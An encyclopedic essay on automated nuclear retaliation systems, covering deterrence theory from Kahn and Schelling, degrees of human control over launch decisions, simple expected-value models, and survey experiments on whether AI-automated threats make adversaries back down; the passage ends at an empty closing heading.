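# Automated retaliation: machines that strike back without a human decision, and whether to regulate them

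## What counts as an automated retaliation system?

An automated retaliation system can, once switched on, detect an attack and launch a counter-strike without a further human decision. The idea belongs mainly to nuclear strategy, because a nuclear attack could kill the people who would otherwise order the response. Similar systems are conceivable in cyber operations and conventional war. Much of the existing machinery for nuclear war is only semi-automatic, meaning that it detects an attack, assesses it or transfers authority by machine but leaves the final launch to a person.

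### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening the attacker with harm that would outweigh any gain. With nuclear weapons, the threat depends on what would survive the attack. If an enemy could destroy a state's whole arsenal in one surprise attack, the state would have nothing left to threaten with, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire first. Nuclear powers therefore try to preserve the ability to launch a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been hit.

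Some nuclear forces are more likely to survive an attack than others. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by the US Congress, judged American missile submarines on patrol highly survivable. Bombers at known air bases are more exposed, but they can leave with enough warning. The owner cannot move missiles in fixed silos out of the way, even if sensors detect the incoming warheads.

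Surviving weapons also need someone to order their use. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill the leaders, or cut the links, needed to order retaliation. It targets nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns and commands its nuclear forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) estimates that the American network has more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) puts the number at 250. These systems include early-warning radars, infrared satellites, hardened communications satellites, and aircraft that serve as command posts if those on the ground are lost.

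### Thirty minutes or less

Long-range missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to the American coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. To retaliate before the warheads damaged American weapons or command links, a president would have to receive warning, decide and launch within that time. American launch procedures take about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes of a 30-minute flight for warning and decision together.

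Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gave a minute-by-minute timeline of the U.S. response to a Russian attack. A satellite detects a missile's plume one minute after launch. By the fourth minute, warning teams must report whether their confidence in the threat is nil, medium or high. The president hears the options at about the ninth minute, deliberates from roughly the tenth to the seventeenth, and then gives an order, which the Pentagon sends out in a message half the length of a tweet. U.S. missile crews fire between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. The seven minutes for deliberation are consistent with the estimate of less than ten in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight would land while the president was still deliberating, and Blair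 thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably escape detection.

Launch on warning means launching missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any enemy missile has landed. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it means acting on sensor data alone. Officials have long disliked this tradeoff. A critique from the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but argued that policy should not require such a fast decision.

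Chambers and colleagues dispute the idea that short warning time locks a president into a fixed sequence from alarm to launch. They point out that a president can always wait, and that successive administrations have kept launch on warning as an option while adopting a policy of not relying on it. With submarines at sea, the United States could still retaliate if it lost its silos. But they also note that, even with those submarines, a president who thought the command network was fragile, or who expected to die, might feel pressure to order a strike while the order could still get through. Automated retaliation specifically addresses the fear of losing the chance to give that order.

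### The four steps of retaliation

Chambers and colleagues divide a nuclear decision into assessing the situation, choosing a course of action and directing the force. When studying automation, it helps to split assessment into sensing and interpreting, because machines already do much more of the sensing. Retaliation then has four steps: detect an attack, judge whether it is real, decide to respond, and transmit the order. A state can automate any of these steps and leave the others to people.

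Detection is already largely automatic. Infrared satellites detect a launch and send the data to several command centres at once, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight.

In the American system, people still help judge whether an attack is real. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, officers confirm the readings on automated displays by voice with the sensor sites, and look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. This guards against false alarms. If each source gave a false alarm one time in a thousand, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong together one time in a million. This protection is lost if a single fault, for instance in a computer that combines the two streams, can corrupt both. The final assessment also depends on the judgement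 of the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, and takes account of the state of international relations. An automatic version would need to replace that judgement with a fixed threshold, such as a minimum number of missiles detected by both kinds of sensor, or a set of nuclear detonations on home soil.

The third step is the decision to respond, which in the United States requires the president's explicit authorisation. Automating it requires only a rule that links certain readings to a certain war plan, and an electrical relay could carry out that rule. Artificial intelligence is not necessary for this step, although it could change the quality of the judgements the rule relies on. This step can be partly automated too, for example by having software draw up the options from which a leader chooses.

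Transmission carries the order to the weapons. In Blair's account, the message contains unlock codes and authentication codes, and crews check the authentication codes against codes they hold before they fire. The E-6B, an American command aircraft, can bypass part of this chain and launch land-based missiles itself if the underground control centres are out of action. People aboard the aircraft would still do the launching, but the remote link from a command post to the missiles is old technology.

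Each step in retaliation can be automated separately, so the number of people involved is a poor guide to how automatic a system is. For example, officers might confirm that an attack is real, after which a computer executes a set plan. Several people take part, but none of them decides whether retaliation is the right response. If machines instead handle every step except the decision, a leader makes that choice but may have no independent way to check what the screen shows.

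### Degrees of human control

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop" of decision and action. A human in the loop must authorise the strike. A human on the loop can only interrupt it. A human out of the loop has no part in it once the system is on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons matches these roles to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

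The vocabulary comes from conventional weapons and fits nuclear retaliation imperfectly. The Pentagon classifies autonomous weapons by who selects the target, but in a nuclear war the targets may come from plans drawn up years before, so who authorises the launch matters more. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on such weapons, defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that people can stop before it does unacceptable damage. That kind of supervision is more limited for nuclear weapons. The operator of a defensive gun can cease fire after a bad first shot, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a human on the loop of a nuclear launcher could intervene only between the alarm and the launch. The nuclear states also have no agreed definitions of these terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop"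 and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

A system's category can depend on how its owner runs it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can perform a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in the field an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack. A change of orders could therefore move the same hardware from one category to another. For a nuclear system, the mode of operation would then matter at least as much as the design, and would be much harder for an outsider to see.

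Launch on warning, predelegation and semi-automatic systems are easy to confuse with automation. Launch on warning refers to the timing of a launch. A president can decide to launch on warning without any automation, and an automatic system could wait until warheads have exploded. Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Like automation, it is a response to the threat of decapitation, but a general or a submarine captain still decides whether to launch, and may refuse. A semi-automatic system can combine automation with predelegation by having a machine pass authority to a particular crew once contact with the leadership is lost.

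The last term, fail-deadly, describes a design in which the loss of contact itself helps to trigger retaliation. In a fail-safe design, by contrast, a fault or a lost signal leaves the weapons inert. For example, an American missile crew that receives no valid order does not fire. A fail-deadly design stops an enemy from escaping punishment by cutting communication links. But a power failure or a broken cable can also look like the start of a war, so a designer would want further conditions before any launch.

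### The doomsday machine

The popular image of automatic retaliation is the doomsday machine, a hypothetical device that would automatically destroy life on Earth if a stated line were crossed. The American strategist Herman Kahn described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) as a computer connected to a huge store of hydrogen bombs. He used it to examine the logic of deterrence and did not recommend building it. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the idea famous.

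Kahn's doomsday machine acts without a human decision and kills everyone, including its owners and the people of every neutral country. An automated retaliation system has only the first property. It would launch ordinary forces at chosen targets, and its owner could connect it to a handful of missiles or a whole arsenal. Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian backup system for ordering retaliation if the leadership is destroyed, is often called a "doomsday machine", but its weapons are ordinary nuclear missiles.

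The objection that a system could kill all of humanity is decisive against Kahn's doomsday machine but doesn't apply to a launcher with ten missiles. Objections about error and the loss of human judgement apply to both, though a mistake by the launcher would leave survivors, and perhaps an enemy able to strike back.

### Switching on and ordering a strike

Someone has to build even a fully automatic system and switch it on, perhaps in a crisis. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons treats this activation as separate from the choice to attack a particular target. It covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention "once activated", so a weapon can count as autonomous even though a person switched it on.

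A leader who orders a strike can assess a particular event, such as a radar track, an explosion or silence from the capital, whereas someone who switches on an automatic system approves a rule and must consider every set of readings that might satisfy it, including those no one has foreseen. The risk of a false trigger also grows the longer the system is on. If the chance on any one day is *q*, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With an invented figure of one in 10,000 a day, the risk over a month is about 0.3 per cent. The daily risk could be higher in a crisis than in peacetime, since forces would be moving and sensors would have more to misread.

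Deciding in advance to retaliate has some advantages. The decision can draw on days of advice and technical scrutiny, while a president under attack may have seven minutes. It can also be reversed, at least while the person who made it is alive and in contact with the system. But a decapitation strike would kill that person or cut off contact, and there might then be nobody left to notice that the readings were wrong or that the war had a different cause.

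Some official language blurs the distinction between deciding to switch a system on and deciding to launch. US policy requires "human judgment" over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service explains can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, without manual control of it. On that reading, a careful decision to switch a system on might meet this requirement, even if no person authorised the launch itself.

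The table compares four arrangements on this basis. It includes the missile-defence battery for contrast, because the battery fires without individual approval but targets the incoming weapon, not the country that sent it. The directive makes supervised defences of this kind easier to approve when they protect people on bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual control.

| Arrangement | Detect an attack | Judge it real | Decide to respond | Transmit the order |
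|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead man's switch | Machine registers that a regular signal has stopped | No separate check; silence counts as an attack | Fixed when a person armed it | Machine |
| Missile-defence battery in automatic mode | Machine | Machine, under human supervision | Machine; an operator can halt it | Machine, to an interceptor |
| Launch on warning, as in the United States | Machine | Machine and officers together | President | People, over machine links |
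| Fully automatic launcher | Machine | Machine, by a preset threshold | Fixed when a person switched it on | Machine |

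## Why would a state commit itself to automatic retaliation?

Weapons that would survive an attack can still fail to deter one if the attacker doubts that anyone would fire them. Suppose a surprise strike has destroyed half a country. Retaliation would kill millions of people on the other side without bringing back the dead, and it might provoke another attack on the cities still standing. A surviving leader could reasonably decide against it, and an attacker who expects that decision may not be deterred.

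A state that threatens retaliation faces a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how states might reassure each other about powerful AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to act or not act in some way in the future. The pledge is credible if adversaries believe that the state will keep it. The paper also cites a stricter test from the game theorist Reinhard Selten, under which adversaries believe the pledge because keeping it would be rational when the time came. A threat of nuclear revenge can easily fail that test. Herman Kahn predicted that once a president's anger had cooled, revenge might make less sense than "trying to make the best of a bad situation", in a passage reproduced in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of his writing.

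Reputation supports most promises between states, because a leader who breaks one loses standing at home and abroad. But Patell and Guest point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which assumes the dealings will continue. A country in ruins may have few dealings left to protect. Whoever is in command by then also may not have made the threat or feel bound by it.

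### Giving up control

The best-known answers come from the American economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats deterrence as a form of bargaining in which a threat is meant to prevent an act, not avenge it. To make the threat believable, the threatener must show that he would have no choice but to carry it out, or arrange matters so that he would want to. Schelling's example was the American troops in Europe, whose acknowledged purpose was to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether it wished to fight or not. A state that says only that it "may" retaliate admits that it could still choose not to.

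The game of chicken shows how a player can gain by losing the power to choose. Two drivers head towards each other, and whoever swerves first loses. If neither swerves, both die. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, supposes that one driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. That car can now only go straight, so the other driver does best to swerve.

In Schelling's terms, a firm commitment is equivalent to moving first in a game where one would otherwise move second. A defender normally moves second, deciding whether to retaliate only after the attack, when retaliation can no longer prevent it. With an automatic system, the defender decides beforehand, and the attacker must choose knowing that decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this logic to automated nuclear launch. Unless its designers program it to account for the consequences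 of nuclear war, a computer will follow its launch rule regardless of them.

Political scientists usually describe such moves as "tying hands", which means making the consequences of going back on one's word worse. A fully irrevocable launcher goes further by removing the option of restraint. Less drastically, states can authorize officers in advance to retaliate. Schelling also mentions proposals to give responsibility for retaliation to whoever has the strongest resolve, for instance by sharing nuclear weapons with allies. An autocrat who distrusts his generals may prefer a machine to either method.

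### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat can also work without being certain. Schelling described threats in which the final decision to act is partly outside the threatener's control. The uncertainty might come from a false alarm, an officer's panic, a third party or a fault in the decision process. For example, if Soviet aggression put American forces on high alert, it would raise the risk of a war that neither government had chosen. That risk might deter Soviet leaders even if they were sure that no American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over the aggression.

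Schelling illustrated how such a threat works with a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun away. The danger has to be real, or the hitchhiker will ignore it, but small enough for the driver to bear while the hitchhiker decides. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver would have nothing to threaten with.

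This argument supports full automation less than the steering wheel argument does. A one-in-twenty risk of all-out war may be enough to deter, and if deterrence fails, the state that made the threat still has a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding that war. A system that is certain to retaliate removes that chance. Nuclear states also create some risk of this kind in any serious crisis, without building a special system to do so.

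### Kahn's machine and why he rejected it

Kahn's doomsday machine was the extreme case of certain retaliation. In an excerpt from *On Thermonuclear War* that Air Force Magazine republished as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he put its cost at perhaps $10 billion and suggested burying it thousands of feet underground. Hundreds of sensors across the United States would send data to its computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

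According to Wohlstetter's compendium, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The machine does well on most of this list. It threatens everyone on Earth, an enemy could not reach it, and anyone could understand its rule. It would have cost ten billion dollars, a large sum in 1960, but it would have replaced much else. In a passage in Quotewise's collection *Herman Kahn*, Kahn even accepted that the machine would keep the probability of accidents and miscalculations to a minimum.

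Kahn objected to the Doomsday Machine because it could not be adequately controlled. He asked what would happen if deterrence failed, and answered that the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". A malfunction could kill one or two billion people. Replacing the computer with a reliable switch for leaders would not solve the problem, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. Kahn thought that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodation to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine. Daniel Ellsberg, who later wrote a book about American nuclear planning, recalls that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built one or would build one.

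Kahn was troubled that some scientists and engineers liked the idea of a doomsday machine. He thought they had concentrated on making deterrence as effective as possible and had neglected the consequences of failure. The same mistake is possible with a much smaller system. Kahn's example was the "Homicide Pact Machine", an arrangement that would automatically destroy both countries if either attacked the other. This is closer to a real automated retaliation system, and Kahn considered it better than the doomsday machine for neutral countries. But he thought it had many of the same drawbacks and was more dangerous in one respect, because people had stopped finding it bizarre.

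### When would automation add deterrence?

A simple model shows when automation would change an attacker's decision. Suppose the attacker gains *G* if no reply comes, loses *L* if one does, and puts the chance of a reply at *r*. The expected value of attacking is (1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*, so attack pays only if

*r* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Schelling derived a threshold of the same form, 1/(1 + *X*), by setting the adversary's gain at 1 and the loss at *X*.

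Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker would gain *G* = 10 if the state did not retaliate and lose *L* = 1,000 if it did. An attacker that sees a 5 per cent chance of human leaders retaliating expects to lose about 40 by attacking, so it is already deterred. An automatic system that made retaliation certain would raise the expected loss to 1,000 without changing the decision. If the attacker instead puts the chance of human retaliation at 0.5 per cent, it expects to gain about 5 by attacking, and automation would deter it. With these numbers, automation adds deterrence only when the attacker thinks the chance of human retaliation is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

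That condition is hard to meet. Human retaliation requires someone who is able to give the order and chooses to do so. If the attacker thinks that each of these has a one-in-ten chance, and that enough weapons would survive, the combined chance is 1 per cent. To put the chance lower, an attacker would have to be very confident that it could kill or cut off the leadership, or that the leadership would be unwilling to retaliate. Kahn doubted that an enemy could be so confident. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, he argued that an enemy could never be certain that the United States would not use its weapons "accidentally, irresponsibly, or in desperation".

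The result depends heavily on the numbers, as the table shows. For a desperate attacker, who expects to lose *D* by doing nothing, the threshold becomes (*G* + *D*)/(*G* + *L*).

| Case | Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Loss from not attacking *D* | Attack pays if the chance of a reply is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out reply | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Smaller prize, same reply | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
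| Limited reply | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| Attacker wrongly expects to intercept most of the reply | 10 | 100 (as perceived) | 0 | 9% |
| Desperate attacker | 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Attacker who expects destruction either way | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss, so shrinking both in proportion does not change it. If the prize is smaller but the reply is still all-out, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of human retaliation may fall even faster. Few people would believe that a president would begin a nuclear war over a border town. Automation could therefore make the most difference in minor disputes, where an automatic nuclear reply would also be most out of proportion to the offence. Schwartz and Horowitz presented a threat of roughly this kind to British legislators and members of the public in survey experiments.

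Misperception can strengthen or weaken deterrence. An attacker who overestimates the defender's resolve will hold back even from a state that would never retaliate. One who wrongly expects to shoot down most of the returning missiles might attack despite an 8 per cent chance of a reply. Making the reply certain would deter this attacker, but not one who expected to destroy or intercept every missile.

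The case for automation is strongest when the potential attacker is desperate, up to a point. A state that expects to lose 500 by waiting would attack if it thought a human reply was 30 per cent likely, but not if it thought a reply was certain. However, no threat will deter a state that expects to be destroyed whether or not it attacks. That expectation may be mistaken. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how two rational players might each become more likely to strike because each fears what the other fears. A launcher that looks ready to fire could add to such fears, even if its owner built it only for retaliation.

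The model assumes that attackers calculate and care only about expected value. Schelling himself warned that assuming rational behaviour could produce a caricature. Kahn suspected that a small risk of utter destruction deters nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. If so, in the first case in the table, even a chance well below 1 per cent that humans would retaliate might be enough to deter an attack, and automation would add less.

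Another omission is the risk to the state that makes the threat. Schelling accounted for this by comparing the state to the owner of a watchdog. The more readily the dog bites burglars, the more often it will bite innocent visitors. Suppose the owner gains 1 if the threat works and loses *Y* if it is carried out by accident. The threat is worth making only if the chance of an accident is below 1/(1 + *Y*), which for *Y* = 100 is again about 1 per cent. The best threat is then the weakest one that still deters. A system that retaliates with certainty is far stronger than that, although a well-designed machine might have fewer accidents than the watchdog comparison implies. Kahn reported that most people, when they had to choose, preferred a force that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack over one that no enemy could disable but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war.

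### A secret machine deters nobody

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will answer an attack. Strangelove, the American president's scientific adviser, explains that the machine is credible because its decision is automatic and irrevocable, but objects that it is pointless if kept secret. The Soviet leadership had planned to announce it the following Monday, so the president learns of it from the Soviet ambassador only after a rogue American general has sent bombers against the Soviet Union.

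In the model, *r* is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation. A secret system raises the actual chance but not *r*, so its owner takes on the risk of accidents without gaining any extra deterrence. The Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter is therefore puzzling if the system was meant to deter.

A rival might not believe a state that announces it has automated retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives three reasons. Leaders dislike giving up control over their most important decisions. They are unlikely to let a rival inspect the code, since the rival might find a weakness. And if automation brings an advantage, a state has an incentive to claim falsely that it has automated. But a leader who publicly declares that a system is running puts his reputation at stake, and the rival may be able to confirm the claim through spies or intercepted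 messages.

How strongly an attacker must believe in a commitment depends on how likely a reply must be to deter the attack. The *Los Angeles Times* (1991) wrote of President George H. W. Bush's threats against Iraq that in chicken "a dubious commitment is as good as none at all". American generals, members of Congress and commentators were openly contradicting the message that there was no turning back. Schwartz and Horowitz think that partial belief can be enough. Both can be right, at different thresholds. Suppose an attacker puts the chance of a human reply at 0.5 per cent, and the chance that a working automatic system exists at *p*. The total chance of a reply is *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.005. *p* needs to be only about half of one per cent to reach the 1 per cent threshold, but nearly 20 per cent to reach the 20 per cent threshold for a limited reply.

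A rumour might therefore be enough to deter an all-out attack. This weakens the case for building the system, because a state could spread the rumour without taking on the danger of a real launcher. However, Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a leader caught bluffing would face more suspicion the next time.

### No room to correct or bargain

A preset rule makes no allowance for unforeseen causes, so an irrevocable system might retaliate for a limited attack that the enemy already regrets. A person could negotiate, but an adversary cannot reason with a computer in the same way. The threat may also make the first attack larger because, as Schelling observed, if any transgression brings all-out retaliation, an enemy who decides to defy the threat has every incentive to start with an all-out strike.

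A defender of automation could answer that the threat is credible because no one can revoke the retaliation once triggered. If someone can override the launch, the attacker can hope that they will. The designer could also restrict the trigger to extreme circumstances, such as many nuclear explosions on the state's own territory followed by silence from the leadership. Until then, leaders could negotiate as usual and switch the system off if they lost confidence in it.

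A narrow trigger meets much of the objection, but it gives no protection against smaller attacks, and if the system has an off switch, an enemy can demand in a crisis that the state use it. Bargaining can also still be valuable after a heavy attack. Schelling argued that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare the enemy if it complies. The same applies during a war, because each government has a reason to stop while some cities survive on both sides. A launcher that fires everything at once removes the attacker's reason to hold back a second wave.

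### When both sides commit

If both drivers in the game of chicken throw away their steering wheels, they crash. Kahn described a nuclear equivalent in which the United States draws up a criminal code for the Soviet Union and programs a machine to blow up the world at any violation. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. National Review's *Msm in The Movies* quotes the Soviet ambassador in *Dr. Strangelove* as saying that the deciding reason for building the machine was a report that the Americans were working on something similar. *Chicken (game)* includes a passage in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell objects to the whole contest because statesmen might play it safely a few times, but sooner or later neither side would be willing to back down.

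If two automatic systems each retaliate only for a nuclear attack on their owner's territory, both can go indefinitely without firing, because neither side needs to make such an attack in peacetime. The danger of a direct clash comes from systems that retaliate for disputed acts, such as sending troops into a third country.

However, even if two states' systems were purely retaliatory, a false launch by one would be a real attack on the other, whose system would respond as designed. If each system had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false launch in a given year, and the faults were independent, the chance of at least one false launch that year would be 1 − 0.999², or about 0.2 per cent.

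## Do automated threats make an adversary back down?

History offers little evidence on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable, because the Soviet Union never told the Americans about Perimeter, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). The most direct evidence comes from surveys. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of the preprint *Out of the Loop*, reports three experiments on British citizens and Members of Parliament. The experiments concern coercion, the threat of force to make another state act or hold back. In them, an invader makes the threat to keep other states from interfering.

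### The Estonia scenario

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding large parts of the east, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Russia has now invaded Estonia. Estonia is a NATO member and has a claim to allied help, and Britain leads the NATO force stationed there. Respondents say whether Britain should join its allies in using missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian troops.

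Putin's threat comes in three versions. In the ambiguous version, he warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and adds only that Russian radar and satellites could detect them. In both explicit versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries "at the first sign" of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz left out the threat of a massive barrage because respondents might have dismissed it as suicidal.

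The two explicit versions differ in who controls the launch. In one, respondents read that "Putin would make the final decision". In the other, they read that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO attack, and that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". In both versions, respondents read that British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, they also read that the launch system "has been turned on".

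The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the British public. According to the preprint, all read the ambiguous threat and answered questions about it. About half then read the human-controlled threat and half the automated one, and everyone answered again. The change in each person's answers (a within-subject comparison) shows the effect of making the threat explicit, while the difference between the two groups (a between-subject comparison) shows the effect of automation.

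The second survey, in February 2024, had about 1,060 respondents. It left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, used the softer wording with 117 MPs. Because there were so few MPs, the researchers showed each one both explicit threats in random order and compared the answers. This design can detect smaller effects, but respondents can more easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological studies that found little distortion from this.

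### Results

Making the threat explicit had a large effect even without automation. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 per cent when the threat was explicit. Support for defying the threat fell from 54 per cent when it was ambiguous to 45 per cent when it was explicit.

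The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
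| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The most consistent result is that automation made the public more likely to believe the threat. This effect held with the softer wording, and in a later article Schwartz and Horowitz reported an increase of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, apparently from the second survey. The evidence that automation made people less willing to defy Russia is weaker. In the first survey, 20 per cent were "strongly opposed" to defying the threat with automation and 10.9 per cent without it, but between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported defiance. In the second survey, the difference was in the expected direction but could not be distinguished from chance.

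Automation also made the public more afraid that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO respected the red line. That fear could help the state making the threat, since it is a reason to end the crisis quickly. It could also weaken the threat, because complying protects NATO less if a launch may come anyway.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected a backlash against automation, with people becoming more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. In the first survey, explicit threats did produce this backlash compared with the ambiguous threat, but automation did not significantly increase it. The researchers suggest that feelings about Russia were already too strong to change much. They did not ask MPs these questions.

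### Why did MPs back down?

The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, yet they thought Russia about equally likely to carry out either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily accept an unprecedented machine as an excuse for abandoning Estonia.

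The first explanation holds only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself. Suppose an MP is confident that the human-controlled threat has a 39 per cent chance of leading to a launch, but thinks the chance for the automated one is equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent. The average is 39 per cent in both cases, so someone who cared only about expected losses would treat the threats alike. Many people avoid gambles with unknown odds, and may avoid them more strongly when the stakes are nuclear. The second explanation, about domestic politics, would apply only where leaders have to justify a retreat in public.

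The nine-point difference, about ten of the 117 MPs, could also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.02, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in 50 if automation had no effect. On the full seven-point scale, average opposition to defiance rose only from 2.8 to 3.0, with a p-value of about 0.04 in the preprint. A strict correction for testing three outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.017, which neither result meets. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a lucky result, but repeating the study with more legislators would be more informative than further analysis of these 117.

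### The temptation to bluff

Even if the nine-point effect is real, a working automatic launcher could leave the state that builds it worse off. Suppose NATO has a 50 per cent chance of defying a human-controlled threat, and Putin would then have a 39 per cent chance of launching, roughly the MPs' estimate. The chance of nuclear use is about 20 per cent. Now suppose automation makes NATO nine points more likely to stay out, which cuts the chance of defiance to 41 per cent, but the machine always launches if NATO defies it. The chance of nuclear use roughly doubles, to 41 per cent.

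A successful bluff would serve Russia better. If NATO believed the launcher was automatic but Putin secretly kept control, the chance of defiance would still be 41 per cent and the chance of nuclear use would fall to about 16 per cent. The 50 per cent starting point is invented, and support among MPs is only a rough guide to what NATO would do. But the incentive to bluff holds for a wide range of numbers. Because the target can work this out too, it should suspect that any announced launcher has a hidden override.

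In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on, which largely removed this suspicion. A real government might get only a fragmentary report or a boast on television. If people who doubt the machine exists use their estimate for a human-controlled threat instead, the effect shrinks in proportion to their doubt. Someone who thought it 25 per cent likely that the machine existed would raise their estimate of nuclear use by about 3 percentage points instead of 12. Schwartz and Horowitz think partial belief is enough, but the surveys cannot show whether they are right because no respondent read a version in which the system's existence was in doubt.

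Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automates retaliation to a driver in a game of chicken who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it from the car to show the other driver. Because the automation is software, an adversary cannot easily tell before a crisis what it will do.

A state could try to prove with a demonstration that its retaliation is automated. This could show that a computer can launch a missile, but not whether a leader has kept a way to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the claim to be more believable from a state that is losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his army. Recent progress in AI also makes it easier to believe that a state has the technical ability to automate retaliation.

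Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) model the wider problem in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. One state holds something that another, the challenger, wants, and only the holder knows whether it would fight to keep it. The holder can make a threat that carries a penalty for backing down. If the penalty is large enough, even a holder that would otherwise give in will fight. This deters more challengers, but it leads to war with any challenger that nothing can deter. If the penalty is too small, weak holders bluff, so challengers sometimes test a threat and find that the holder will fight. In both cases, war is more likely than if the holder had shown its resolve through expensive preparations such as military exercises.

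A confirmed automatic launcher resembles a threat that is hard to abandon, while an unproven claim to have one resembles a threat that is easy to abandon. Sawada and colleagues propose automating the signal instead. A state would commit in advance, by law or algorithm, to costly and visible steps that depend on how much it turns out to value what is at stake, but it would still decide whether to fight. Because the rule is fixed beforehand, a weak state could not simply copy a strong one, and even a signal that takes little to send would be informative. In the model, this serves the state better than threats that are too easy to abandon, and leads to fewer wars. However, the adversary must trust that the state will follow its own signalling rule, which is again hard to show if the rule is in software.

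### From survey answers to real crises

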